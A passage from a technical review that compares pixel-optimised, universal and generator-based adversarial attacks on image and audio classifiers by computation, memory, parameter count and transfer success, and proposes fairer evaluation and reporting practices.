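Work on generators has also continued, especially on networks that can each handle many target labels. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) criticises earlier designs for reducing the label to a single list of numbers, which loses spatial detail. Its generator turns the label into a two-dimensional pattern instead.

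### Targeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran the targeted attacks for 300 steps, so their benchmark avoids the main problem that Zhao and colleagues identified. The table again separates ResNet-50 from the other standard models.

| Attack | What the attacker trains | ResNet-50 | Seven other standard models | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | pixels | 57.2% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
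| TTP | generator | 71.1% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| *Everywhere Attack* | pixels | 99.8% | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| M3D | generator | 88.5% | 61.9% | 46.8% |
| L2T | pixels | 100.0% | 77.6% | 56.6% |

L2T was the only pixel-optimised attack to beat M3D on average. It led by about 16 points on the other standard models. But its developers designed it for untargeted attacks, and the benchmark adapted it only by giving it a target label and more steps.

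The logit result looks unusually low. The attack succeeded on only 57.2% of images against its own surrogate, less than the 72.5% that Zhao and colleagues had achieved on a different model. Po+Trip and L2T both reached 100% on the same ResNet-50, so the model's robustness doesn't explain the low rate. The benchmark may have run the logit loss with different image transformations or other settings, so the attack's 14.8% average is weak evidence against the method.

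TTP's result is also low if ResNet-50 was its surrogate. Naseer and colleagues had reported 97.0% on that model, against 71.1% in the benchmark. The gap may be due to different weights, because Wang and colleagues recommend a newer, more robust version of ResNet-50, while a generator from an earlier study would have trained against the old one. The benchmark may also have used different target labels from the ten that Naseer and colleagues used in their test, which could explain the gap too.

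The number of target labels also determines how many generators TTP needs. The benchmark gives each image a target label but doesn't report how many generators it trained. If the labels were drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 1,000 images would have about 632 different labels. One six-block generator for each would require about 5 billion weights in total. The ten-target test needs only ten generators, with about 78 million weights in total.

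Every attack in the table except OPS did badly against most of the defences. M3D succeeded on 80.2% of images against one of the cleaning methods but on no more than 3.5% against any of the other four defences, and L2T showed the same pattern. OPS succeeded on 36% to 70% of images against the defences but averaged only 23.7% on the seven undefended models. Wang and colleagues don't explain this reversal, and they describe all the targeted attacks as having limited effect on defences, so the OPS figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

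### Does parameter count explain the differences?

The number of trained parameters does little to explain which attacks transfer well. In the untargeted benchmark, the basic iterative attack and OPS both optimise 150,528 values per image, but their average success rates were 27.7% and 91.2% respectively.

The same is true among generators. Naseer and colleagues used the same generator architecture for TTP, CDA and the attack by Poursaeed and colleagues. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, their success rates on ResNet-50 were 45.9%, 16.2% and 15.8%. TTP's loss and training procedure therefore nearly tripled the success rate without changing the number of weights. In a separate test, TTP transferred better after one pass through the training data than the others did after 20.

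Using more surrogate models also improves transfer. TTP's success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 45.9% to 71.7% when its generator was trained on four VGG models instead of one. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, switching to four ResNets raised the logit attack's success rate on DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 99.4%. The attacker has to store more surrogate weights in both cases, but the number of trained parameters in the perturbation or generator stays the same.

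A generator can have many weights in total but few per training image. A six-block generator trained on 50,000 images has about 157 weights per image, while a pixel-optimised attack has 150,528 free values per image. The generator can't fit each image separately, so it has to learn patterns that many images share. This may help its attacks transfer from a weak surrogate such as VGG, where the best pixel directions are more specific to that model.

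Which approach optimises more parameters depends on what is counted. In the ten-target comparison, the logit attack optimised about 10,000 perturbations at 299 by 299 pixels, or 2.7 billion values in total, while the ten generators had about 78 million weights. DRA adjusts only pixels during the attack, but if it fine-tunes all of ResNet-50 beforehand, it trains about 25.6 million weights, more than three times as many as a six-block generator.

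None of these studies varies the generator's width while keeping its loss, surrogate and training images fixed, so they don't show whether a generator with 8 million weights would transfer better than one with 2 million.

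## What does each method cost in computation and data?

A per-image pixel-optimised attack needs no preparation, but it runs a new search for every image. A universal perturbation or a generator takes computation in advance, after which each image needs little more. That advance computation is amortised over the later images, so it reduces the total only when there are enough of them. Many evaluations use 1,000 images, and at that size a generator often takes more computation in total than attacking each image separately.

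### Counting the computation

A convenient unit is the multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition. Let F be the cost of running the classifier on one image, B the cost of the gradient with respect to that image, and G the cost of one pass through the generator. Let M be the number of image passes during preparation, which is the number of training images times the number of passes through them. An attack on n images then costs:

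- Per-image, K steps: n × K(F + B)
- Universal perturbation: M(F + B), plus one addition per pixel value for each image
- Generator that takes the image as input: M(3G + F + B) + nG

Each training step takes 3G of computation because it runs the generator forwards, calculates the gradient for every layer's output, and calculates the gradient for every weight. The frozen classifier needs no weight gradients.

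The generator becomes cheaper in total than the K-step attack once n passes the break-even point:

n = M(3G + F + B) / (K(F + B) − G)

If K(F + B) is smaller than G, the generator never repays its training.

### A worked example

One pass through ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 takes about 4.1 billion multiply-adds, and computing the input gradient takes about as many again, so each attack step takes about 8.2 billion. One pass through the six-block generator takes 26.8 billion. A one-step attack therefore takes fewer multiply-adds than a generator pass, but a ten-step attack takes about 82 billion, roughly three times as many as the generator.

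Suppose preparation takes 100,000 image passes, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments. Each generator training pass requires 88.7 billion multiply-adds. The table gives total computation in trillions of multiply-adds, excluding the final run of the classifier that scores each attack.

| Attack | Preparation | Total for 1,000 images | Total for 50,000 images | Total for 1 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
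| Per-image, 10 steps | 0 | 82 | 4,100 | 82,000 |
| Per-image, 300 steps | 0 | 2,460 | 123,000 | 2,460,000 |
| Universal, pixels | 820 | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Generator, image as input | 8,872 | 8,899 | 10,214 | 35,712 |

Including its training, the generator uses less total computation than the ten-step attack after about 161,000 images, and less than the 300-step attack after about 3,600. On the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, the ten-step attack would use less than half as much computation as the generator.

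Preparing the universal perturbation takes about an eleventh as much computation as preparing the generator. Its total computation matches that of a per-image attack after M/K images, which is 10,000 images if the attack takes ten steps per image and about 330 if it takes 300. These totals don't account for the universal perturbation's usually lower success rate.

Some generators need much longer training. TTP, the targeted generator attack by Naseer and colleagues, needs about 2 million generator passes for each target label, including passes on transformed copies of its training photographs. Based on the compute figures above, TTP would match the total computation of a 300-step attack after about 73,000 images per label. The ten-target comparison between TTP and the logit attack used 1,000 images per label.

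### What moves the break-even point

The break-even point falls quickly as the per-image attack gets longer or the generator gets narrower. In the next table, the number of training passes stays at 100,000 while the number of channels in the generator's first layer varies.

| Gradients per image in the pixel attack | 64 channels | 32 channels | 8 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 161,000 | 38,700 | 12,000 |
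| 20 | 64,700 | 18,500 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 11,200 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 300 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 400 |

The eight-channel generator needs only 0.52 billion multiply-adds per pass, so running it takes less computation than even a one-step attack. The calculation assumes that the narrower generators attack equally well after the same training, which may not be true.

Batch size does not affect these figures if the total number of image passes stays the same. If the attacker keeps the number of updates at 5,000 and raises the batch from 20 images to 100, preparation takes five times as much computation and the break-even point rises fivefold.

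A generator with a fixed input has to run only once per batch, so batch size matters more for it. With batches of 20, the 100,000 image passes need 5,000 generator passes. Preparation then takes about 1,220 trillion multiply-adds, only 1.5 times as many as optimising a universal perturbation directly.

When the classifier and the generator both process the full image, resolution has little effect on how their computation compares, since both amounts grow with the image's area. But if the generator works on a 1,024 by 1,024 photograph that ResNet-50 processes at 224 by 224, one generator pass takes as much computation as 68 attack steps.

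A surrogate that takes more computation to run favours the generator, which needs the surrogate only during training. With four surrogates the size of ResNet-50, the break-even point against a ten-step attack drops from 161,000 images to about 37,600. With a surrogate that takes a tenth as much computation as ResNet-50, the generator would never save enough computation to offset its training against an attack of 32 steps or fewer.

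Pixel-optimised attacks may also come to need less computation per step. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports significant redundancy between the steps of an attack, so reusing earlier results could reduce the computation below K(F + B).

### Speed claims from 2018 to 2020

Early papers on generators reported very large speed-ups, usually without counting training time. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported that its generator, AdvGAN, made 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds. The fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds and an optimisation-based attack took more than three hours. AdvGAN was therefore over a million times faster than the optimisation-based attack, but only about six times faster than the fast gradient sign method. The paper acknowledges that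 training the generator takes extra time but doesn't report how much.

*AT-GAN* (2019) includes a more useful baseline, the standard projected gradient descent attack. For 1,000 handwritten digits, the paper's trained generator took 0.2 seconds and the fast gradient sign method took 0.3. Projected gradient descent took 1.8 seconds, nine times as long as the generator.

Poursaeed and colleagues reported a time of 0.28 milliseconds per image, which seems too short for their hardware. If their 57-channel generator followed the standard layout, it would need about 21 billion multiply-adds for a 224 by 224 image. They used Titan Xp graphics cards, which are rated at about 6 trillion multiply-adds a second, so one card would need at least 3.5 milliseconds. For a street scene, the larger generator needs about 2 trillion multiply-adds, and their reported 335.73 milliseconds is much closer to the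 expected time. The 0.28 milliseconds may come from code that stopped the timer before the card had finished.

The 214-fold speed-up for audio comes from Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*. They attacked three kinds of audio classifier, and the largest speed-up was on a system that identifies speakers:

| Attack on speaker recognition | Targeted success | Seconds per clip |
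|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.65% | 0.05 |
| Projected gradient descent | 97.47% | 4.33 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.08% | 10.74 |
| Generator | 98.35% | 0.05 |

The generator was 214 times faster than Carlini and Wagner's attack. It was 86 times faster than projected gradient descent, and 27 and 37 times faster on the other two classifiers. It was no faster than the fast gradient sign method, but it succeeded far more often.

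This comparison also omits training. The generator trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 100 clips, or a million clip passes, each needing a gradient through the classifier. At about 0.065 seconds per iteration, projected gradient descent ran for roughly 67 iterations per clip. Training therefore used about as many gradients as attacking 15,000 clips separately, which is more than the 8,896 clips in the speaker test set.

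Speed matters for live audio too, because the clips last 1.75 seconds and both slow attacks take longer than that. An attack that adapts to the clip can't even start until the clip ends. Xie and colleagues therefore also made universal perturbations, which an attacker can prepare before anyone speaks. With these, success on speaker recognition fell from 98.35% to 89.59%.

### Comparisons that count training

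*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) reports times for both training and use, all measured on the same type of graphics card. The study tested the robustness of four detectors that distinguish AI-made images from real photographs. It compared a generator of about 8 million parameters, close to the size of the six-block design, with MIG and MuMoDIG, two attacks that optimise the pixels of each image separately.

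| Detector | Generator training | MIG, seconds per image | Break-even against MIG | MuMoDIG, seconds per image | Break-even against MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 | 608 images | 5.55 | 1,730 images |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 | 7,956 images | 0.49 | 5,954 images |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 | 1,296 images | 2.16 | 4,693 images |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 | 1,322 images | 2.35 | 4,998 images |

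Once trained, the generator took about 13 milliseconds per image whichever detector it attacked, because it no longer had to run the detector. The pixel-optimised attacks took longer against larger detectors. Against GramNet, which is built on a small ResNet-18, the generator had the shortest training time but the highest break-even points.

The three attacks were almost equally strong against the detector used to make them. On average, the detectors caught 90.4% of the AI-made images before the attack. Afterwards they caught 0.7% with the generator, 1.6% with MIG and 0.4% with MuMoDIG. The pixel-optimised attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, transferred better. Detectors not used to make the attack caught 68.0% of the generator's images, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG. The break-even points therefore apply to white-box use, where the attacks are about equally effective.

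The break-even point depends on which attack is used as the baseline. Ordinary projected gradient descent brought the average down to 2.9%, but Awad and colleagues don't report its speed. It is probably faster than MIG and MuMoDIG, which combine gradients from several points, so using it as the baseline would raise the break-even point.

Whether the generator saves time overall also depends on how many images are attacked. Each generator was trained for one detector and one source of AI-made images, and each such pair had 2,000 test images. For that many images, training and running the generator took less total time than MIG on three detectors, but less than MuMoDIG only on D³. In one experiment with RINE, the attack's success rate reached nearly 99% by the third pass through the training data, and later passes mainly improved image quality. Three passes would take about 690 seconds, and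 the generator would then take less total time than MIG beyond about 90 images and less than MuMoDIG beyond about 320.

Generators differ even more in how much training they need. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) introduces ReasonBreak, a generator whose perturbations protect privacy by stopping AI models from working out where a photograph was taken. ReasonBreak trained for 6.5 hours on one graphics card and then processed about 500 photographs in 5 minutes 20 seconds. M-Attack, which optimises each image separately, needed no training but took 43.5 minutes to process the same number. If the timings come from similar cards, ReasonBreak takes less total time than M-Attack, including training, after about 5,100 images.

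AnyAttack, an earlier generator in the same comparison, took 2.5 minutes for the 500 photographs, after about a week of training on three GPUs. Counting the time on all three, its total GPU time, including training, matches M-Attack's at about 369,000 images. Someone who downloads the trained weights can skip the training.

Universal perturbations are quick to prepare by comparison. Shafahi and colleagues optimised one on 5,000 ImageNet photographs for ten passes, which took 482 seconds for Inception-v1 and 953 for VGG-16. The original universal algorithm took 9,856 and 6,076 seconds with the same images and number of passes. The faster method also reduced accuracy on new images further, to 19.8% and 22.5%, compared with 40.7% and 36.0% for the original.

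### Memory during training and use

Both methods use most of their memory to store layer outputs. For a 224 by 224 image, the convolutions in ResNet-50 output about 11.1 million numbers, and those in the six-block generator output another 20.2 million. At four bytes per number, a batch of 32 images needs 1.4 gigabytes for a pixel-optimised attack, which stores only the ResNet-50 outputs, and 4.0 gigabytes for generator training, which stores both. The generator's weights, their gradients and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight add only about 0.13 gigabytes.

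Actual memory use is higher, because software also saves other intermediate results. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a residual generator on an RTX 4090 graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. With one vision transformer as the surrogate, a batch of 32 images used over 90% of that memory. With two surrogates that divided the image more finely, only six images fitted at once.

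Running a generator in several steps for each perturbation takes more memory, because every step adds another set of outputs to store. *GENADA* (2026), a generator-based attack on time-series models, avoids passing gradients back through all the steps. It also starts training with a few steps and gradually adds more.

After training, the generator becomes the method that needs less memory. The six-block generator needs about 31 megabytes for its weights and doesn't have to save layer outputs to compute a gradient. A per-image attack still needs memory for those outputs and for the surrogate's weights, which take about 102 megabytes for ResNet-50.

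### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The computation a generator needs per pass depends on how many weights it has and how often it uses each one. The six-block generator uses each weight in about 3,400 multiplications per pass on average, while a fully connected layer uses each weight in one. Hayes and Danezis's generator has 20 times as many weights as the six-block generator but needs fewer than 1 billion multiply-adds per pass, compared with 26.8 billion for the six-block generator.

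The street-scene experiments probably show the same effect. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 132.82 milliseconds per image for their U-Net, less than half the residual generator's time. If the U-Net's layers widened as they do in pix2pix, it had roughly 530 million weights, about nine times as many as the residual generator. Many of a U-Net's weights are in layers that work on very small grids, so those weights add little computation.

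Training time can also vary while the number of trained parameters stays the same. Wu and colleagues used the same type of generator throughout and trained it for one pass over 1.28 million images. Training took about 4 hours with the fastest surrogate and 25 hours with the slowest pair.

Pixel-optimised attacks vary even more. On ResNet-50, Niu and colleagues measured 43.5 images per second for the basic momentum attack, 4.9 for GGS and 0.25 for RAP, which looks for perturbations that still work after small changes. All three adjust only the pixel values, but the momentum attack calculates ten gradients per image, GGS calculates 200, and RAP makes 400 updates, most of them with eight inner iterations.

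Extra gradients don't necessarily need more memory, because the attack can calculate them one after another. GGS used 8.78 gigabytes and the momentum attack 8.37, both with batches of 64. RAP used 21.3 gigabytes with batches of only 16.

Using fewer parameters may not save any time. Low-rank perturbations take about as long to optimise as full ones, and adversarial training with the 120-parameter learned optimiser takes about twice as long as with projected gradient descent.

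### Data, access and tuning

A per-image attack needs only the image under attack and a surrogate model. The other methods need a training set, whose size varies widely. Awad and colleagues used 4,000 images to train each generator, while Wu and colleagues used all 1.28 million ImageNet training images.

Weng and colleagues found that 100 images could be enough, but Shafahi and colleagues found that their universal attack on Inception-v3 improved significantly once the training images outnumbered ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A smaller training set doesn't always save computation. Shafahi and colleagues made 100 passes through a set of 500 images and ten through a set of 5,000, so they processed 50,000 images in both cases, counting repeats.

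Once the generator is trained, an attacker no longer needs the target's weights, a setting that Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox". If the developer later changes the model, the attacker must either retrain the generator or hope that the old one still works. An attacker who optimises each image directly can switch to the new model immediately.

In adversarial training, the classifier changes at every update, so any attack prepared in advance soon becomes outdated. Shafahi and colleagues therefore update one universal perturbation throughout training, which doubles the training time. A faster version computes the gradients for the perturbation and the classifier's weights in the same backward pass, with almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a universal attack was 91.8% with the full version and 86.1% with the faster one.

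Tuning adds to the computation needed for preparation, because each new setting usually requires another training run. On CIFAR-10 with a step size of 1, Shafahi and colleagues found that plain gradient steps left the classifier with 42.56% accuracy, while momentum, Adam and sign-based steps each left it with between 13% and 14%. An attacker who tried only the plain method would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

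Per-image attacks need tuning too, but the attacker can test settings on a small sample. Using the figures from the worked example, trying five settings of a ten-step attack on 100 images takes 41 trillion multiply-adds. Training the generator five times takes about 44,000 trillion. If all five runs are counted, the generator must attack about 804,000 images, rather than 161,000, before its total computation matches that of the ten-step attack.

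## How can parameter efficiency be measured fairly?

A fair comparison tests both methods on the same attack problem with the same effort, and plots each method's success against the number of parameters it uses. A single number can't replace this curve, because an attack can train few parameters but store or depend on millions.

### Why success per parameter fails

The simplest summary divides the success rate by the number of parameters. Applied to Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attacks, it gives this ranking:

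| Numbers optimised | Success | Percentage points per 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 0.7 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 43 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 162 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 381 |

The attack with the best ratio of success rate to parameter count fails on 44% of the images. If any misclassification counts as success, an attack that adds no perturbation would have an even better ratio. Inception-v3 mislabelled 22.3% of Co and colleagues' unaltered photographs, and dividing that rate by zero parameters gives an infinite ratio.

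The ratio also depends on the unit. A rank-22 perturbation has about a fifth as many numbers as a full one, but takes 118 kilobytes at four bytes per number. A full perturbation can take as little as 18.8 kilobytes, so it can be the smaller of the two when measured in bytes.

### Description length

The description length of a perturbation is the size of the smallest file from which an agreed program can rebuild it. Suppose the budget is 10 and every value in the perturbation is either +10 or −10. One bit records each sign, so the file needs 150,528 bits, or 18.8 kilobytes. The six-block generator's weights take up 31.3 megabytes at 32 bits each. The generator has 52 times as many weights as the perturbation has values, but its file is about 1,665 times as large.

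Sign-based attacks push many values to the limit, but not necessarily all. To use the 18.8-kilobyte figure, an evaluator must set every value to +10 or −10 and test the attack again. If the attack becomes too weak, the file can instead store each value as one of the 21 whole numbers from −10 to +10. This takes about 4.4 bits (log₂ 21) per value, or 82.6 kilobytes in total. The output of a fixed-input generator also fits in 82.6 kilobytes after rounding, however many weights the generator has.

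Rounding the weights can shrink the generator too. It takes 7.8 megabytes at eight bits per weight and would take 0.98 megabytes at one bit, which is still 52 times the size of the sign pattern. Rounding may weaken the generator, so the evaluator needs to test the rounded version as well.

A generator that takes the image as input should be compared with a collection of per-image perturbations. Stored as sign patterns, about 1,665 perturbations take as much space as the generator. A smaller collection takes less space, but it covers only images the attacker has already processed.

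Any report of file size must also give the decoding time. An attacker could store a short training script, a random seed and the name of a public dataset, then rebuild the generator by retraining it. The file would be tiny, but decoding it would require the full training computation.

### What to report

Five figures describe an attack's size and cost:

1. Trained parameters: all the numbers the optimiser adjusts, including the weights of any surrogate that the attacker fine-tunes first.
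2. Stored parameters: the numbers kept for later use, with the file size and number format.
3. Frozen parameters: existing weights that the attack depends on, counted separately for preparation and use. The latent attack on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder trains only 4,096 numbers per image but relies on 83.7 million frozen weights, plus the surrogate.
4. Preparation cost: the computation and training images used before the first attack, including tuning runs that the attacker discards.
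5. Cost per use: the computation for each further image, with the hardware and batch size if the cost is in seconds.

Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report computational cost, because many recent attacks improve transfer by computing gradients on several copies of each image. However, the results tables in their own February 2026 benchmark show only success rates.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) shows how to report the time and computation an attack needs per use. It tested 102 implementations of 20 pixel-optimised attacks and recorded the run time and the number of forward and backward passes through the classifier. On ImageNet, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, APGD scored 98.0 out of 100 and PDPGD scored 97.3. APGD took about three times as long, although both attacks adjust the same number of values.

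Counting forward and backward passes is safer than counting steps, because one step can require many passes if the attack averages gradients or searches for settings as it runs.

### What to hold fixed

The most important condition to match is whether the perturbation may depend on the image. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes universality as a constraint, since one perturbation has to serve every input. A fair comparison should therefore not mix universal and image-dependent perturbations. Weng and colleagues could have compared universal perturbations with each other using their existing procedure, which has an option to give the generator a fixed random input. They chose image input as the default because it is more common.

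Park and colleagues also varied the constraint gradually, using projected gradient descent to make one targeted perturbation for each group of K images. To measure what the perturbations contained, they added the perturbations to photographs, labelled each photograph with its perturbation's target and trained a new classifier on these photographs. With ten classes, the classifier labelled 74.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly when K was 1, 57.4% when K was 8 and 19.1% when K was 256. Sharing a perturbation among more images therefore reduced the useful class information it carried.

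Grouping also allows a comparison at equal storage. For 1,000 images, separate perturbations contain 150.5 million values and a single shared one contains 150,528. Groups of about 19 images need 52 perturbations, which together contain about as many values as the six-block generator has weights. To attack a new image, the attacker could try all 52 on the surrogate and keep the best, which adds 52 forward passes per image.

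The ranking can also depend on the perturbation budget. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compared fine-tuned pixel-optimised attacks with two targeted generators, TTP and C-GSP, at budgets of 16 and 8. The generators lost a much larger share of their success at the smaller budget than the pixel-optimised attacks did. An evaluator should test several budgets and train a generator for each, because clipping the output of a generator trained at 16 to fit a smaller budget could make generators look weaker than they are. The evaluator should also report the root-mean-square change, since two perturbations with the same largest change can differ greatly in overall size.

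Both attacks should use the same surrogate model with identical weights, and the same training images and loss. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated ResNet weights in the torchvision software library, so the evaluator should retrain any generator trained with the old ones. A second comparison should let each attack use its best loss, because Weng and colleagues' ranking changed with the loss.

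Tuning is harder to equalise, because the same settings can suit one attack and handicap another. *FACL-Attack* (2024) ran every pixel-optimised competitor for 100 steps, with a step size of 4 and a perturbation limit of 10, and found that its own generator transferred better. With sign-based steps of that size, a pixel value can reach the limit in three steps and then change only in jumps of 4. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also used 100 steps, but with a step size of 1 and a limit of 8.

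*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) illustrates the same problem. It set the confidence parameter of Carlini and Wagner's attack to zero because the other attacks had no equivalent, though it acknowledged that an attacker might prefer a larger value. Its conclusions therefore apply only to the settings it tested.

Default settings can be misleading too. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all changes, Cinà and colleagues gave the original version of APGD a score of 90.9 and the ART library's version about 26. By default, ART restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the allowed passes before it could look for smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, with a limit on each value, the original version scored 39.1, while another library's version, which used a different default loss, scored 97.

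A fairer rule gives each method the same amount of computation for tuning, on images outside the test set. Tuning should include choosing when to stop, because comparing only final steps can be unfair. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) found that a momentum attack transferred best at an intermediate step. The paper chose the stopping point for each image by leave-one-out validation, which uses results on the other images. If those results come from the target model, an attacker without access to that model couldn't make the same choice. The evaluator can instead use other models to choose the attack's stopping step or the generator's training checkpoint.

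### Curves of success against parameters

Testing each attack at several sizes produces a curve instead of a single point. The evaluator can vary the size of a fixed-input generator by changing the number of channels in its first layer. A directly optimised universal perturbation can be resized by changing its rank, or by optimising a small image and enlarging it to full size. The table gives possible sizes for 224 by 224 images, using the six-block layout for the generators.

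| What changes | Settings | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation resolution | 28, 56, 112, 224 pixels wide | 2,352; 9,408; 37,632; 150,528 |
| Perturbation rank | 5, 22, 56 | 6,720; 29,568; 75,264 |
| Generator width | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 channels | 31,704; 124,464; 493,152; 1.96 million; 7.83 million |

The parameter counts of generators and direct perturbations overlap, so some direct comparisons are possible. A four-channel generator has about as many parameters as a rank-22 perturbation, and an eight-channel generator has slightly fewer than a full perturbation. Each configuration needs separate tuning, because the best learning rate for 64 channels may work poorly for four.

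The curves show which attack is stronger at a given size and which needs fewer parameters to reach a given success rate. If the generator's curve is flat from 8 to 64 channels, the additional 7.7 million weights don't help. If it rises steadily, the weights are useful, but that could be because larger networks are easier to train.

Cinà and colleagues use a similar curve for the perturbation budget. They plot the classifier's remaining accuracy at every budget and calculate the area under the curve, A, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. They also combine the best result that any attack achieved on each image, which gives an area A*. If the clean accuracy is ρ and the combined attack reduces accuracy to zero at budget ε₀, an attack's score on that classifier is

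(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

For example, if a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and ε₀ = 10, then ρε₀ = 9. If A is 4 and A* is 3, the score is 5/6, or 83 out of 100. The final score is the average over several classifiers. It depends on which attacks are compared, because adding a better attack would lower A* and therefore the other attacks' scores.

The area under the curve works less well as a score for parameter counts. On a linear axis up to 7.83 million, every perturbation of up to 150,528 numbers falls in the first 2%. A logarithmic axis would give the small attacks much more weight. Because the choice of axis could determine which attack scores best, the evaluator should publish the whole curve.

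### Controls that separate the explanations

After training a fixed-input generator, the evaluator can save its output, delete the network and compare the saved perturbation with one whose pixels were optimised directly. Both contain 150,528 values, so any remaining difference comes from how the attacker found them. The evaluator can also continue optimising the saved values directly. If this quickly raises the success rate on new images, training the generator had stopped short of the best nearby perturbation.

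A quick test for a generator that takes the image as input is to add each output to a different image. If the attack's success rate hardly changes, the generator is in effect producing a universal perturbation, and one saved output may replace it. A large drop shows that the trained generator relies on matching its output to the image.

A fair comparison should give both attacks the same amount of computation. Weng and colleagues instead gave each kind of attack five passes through the training images. With ResNet-50 and a six-block generator that takes images as input, a generator training pass needs about 10.8 times as much computation as a pass that optimises pixels, so equal computation would allow the pixel-optimised attack about 54 passes. With a fixed-input generator and batches of 20, it would allow between seven and eight passes. Plotting success against computation also shows whether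 either attack was still improving when training stopped.

Running each method with at least five random seeds would give a rough estimate of how much its success rate varies between training runs. Testing on more images reduces only the margin of error from the choice of images, which is about 1.9 percentage points for a 90% success rate on 1,000 images.

The evaluator should run both attacks on the same test images and record whether each attack succeeds on each image. Suppose one attack succeeds on 900 of 1,000 images and the other on 910. The difference is unlikely to be chance if the second attack succeeds on the same 900 images and ten more, but it could easily be chance if each attack succeeds on dozens of images where the other fails.

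Wang and colleagues recommend saving perturbed images in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before measuring transfer. Software often keeps these images as fractional numbers, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 123.4 becomes 123. Rounding has no effect on a perturbation of +10 and −10 added to whole-number pixels, but it can alter a generator's fractional output. PNG is better for the main test because JPG compression changes the pixels again and can push them over the budget.

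The classifier should also process the saved images as it would in normal use. Li and colleagues found that restoring each model's usual resizing and cropping raised average accuracy under a basic iterative attack from 86.2% to 87.8%. Skipping this step makes attacks look slightly stronger than they would be in practice.

### What existing benchmarks standardise

Three benchmarks cover different parts of this procedure.

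| | Cinà and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | untargeted, with full access to the model | transfer | transfer, untargeted and targeted |
| Budget | the whole range | 8 in the main tests | 16 |
| Computation limit | 2,000 forward and backward passes per image | 100 steps | 10 steps, or 300 for targeted attacks |
| Generators | no | yes | yes |
| Main result | score from 0 to 100 | accuracy after the attack | success rate |

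None of them ranks attacks by trained or stored parameters. Cinà and colleagues' method of counting computation would also need to change for generators, because their software resets the count for each image. A trained generator would appear to use no passes through the classifier, however long its training took.

Li and colleagues show why the baseline needs equal computation. The attacks VT, IR and TAIG average many gradients at each step, but their developers attributed their better transfer to more specific features of each design. When Li and colleagues gave simpler attacks the same number of gradients, averaged over randomly altered copies of the image, those attacks transferred slightly better than all three.

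A stronger baseline can also remove an apparent advantage. NAA, which targets important internal features of the surrogate, reduced average accuracy to 72.7%, compared with 91.6% for the basic iterative attack. When Li and colleagues added NAA to a strong combination of image transformations and momentum, accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 42.4% without it.

They tested generators against the same pixel-optimised combination, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The best generator, LTP (listed as GAPF in their results), left the other models with an average accuracy of 52.9%, compared with 31.1% for the pixel-optimised combination. The difference is large, but the tuning was unequal. Li and colleagues found the pixel-optimised combination by searching through many alternatives, while the generators used their developers' implementations. The test was also untargeted, although two of the generators,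 TTP and C-GSP, were designed for targeted attacks.

Generators can also train with image transformations. GE-AdvGAN, for example, uses copies of the perturbed image with altered frequencies. Li and colleagues argue that generators can't directly adopt the pixel-optimised combination, but a fairer test would retrain them with the transformations from that combination and tune their settings with a similar search.

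Shared code helps with the implementation problems that Cinà and colleagues found. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) provides another open collection of ten transfer attacks in a common framework. To measure parameter efficiency, such collections would also need to record the resources each attack uses in preparation and the size of its files.

### A model results table

The following example shows how an evaluator could report four targeted attacks. The success rates and training lengths are invented, but the sizes and computation follow from the designs described earlier. The surrogate is ResNet-50, the per-image attack takes 100 steps, and computation is measured in trillions of multiply-adds.

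| Invented example | Per-image pixels | Universal pixels | Generator for one label | Generator for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can adapt to the image | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mean success over five seeds (range) | 90% (89–91%) | 60% (58–62%) | 85% (82–87%) | 80% (76–83%) |
| Trained parameters | 150,528 per image | 150,528 per label | 7.83 million per label | 8.55 million |
| File needed for later use | 102 MB, the surrogate | 18.8 KB per label | 31.3 MB per label | 34.2 MB |
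| Frozen parameters in preparation | none | 25.6 million | 25.6 million | 25.6 million |
| Frozen parameters in use | 25.6 million | none | none | none |
| Preparation, including tuning | 0 | 820 per label | 8,872 per label | 44,360 |
| Computation per image | 0.82 | almost 0 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

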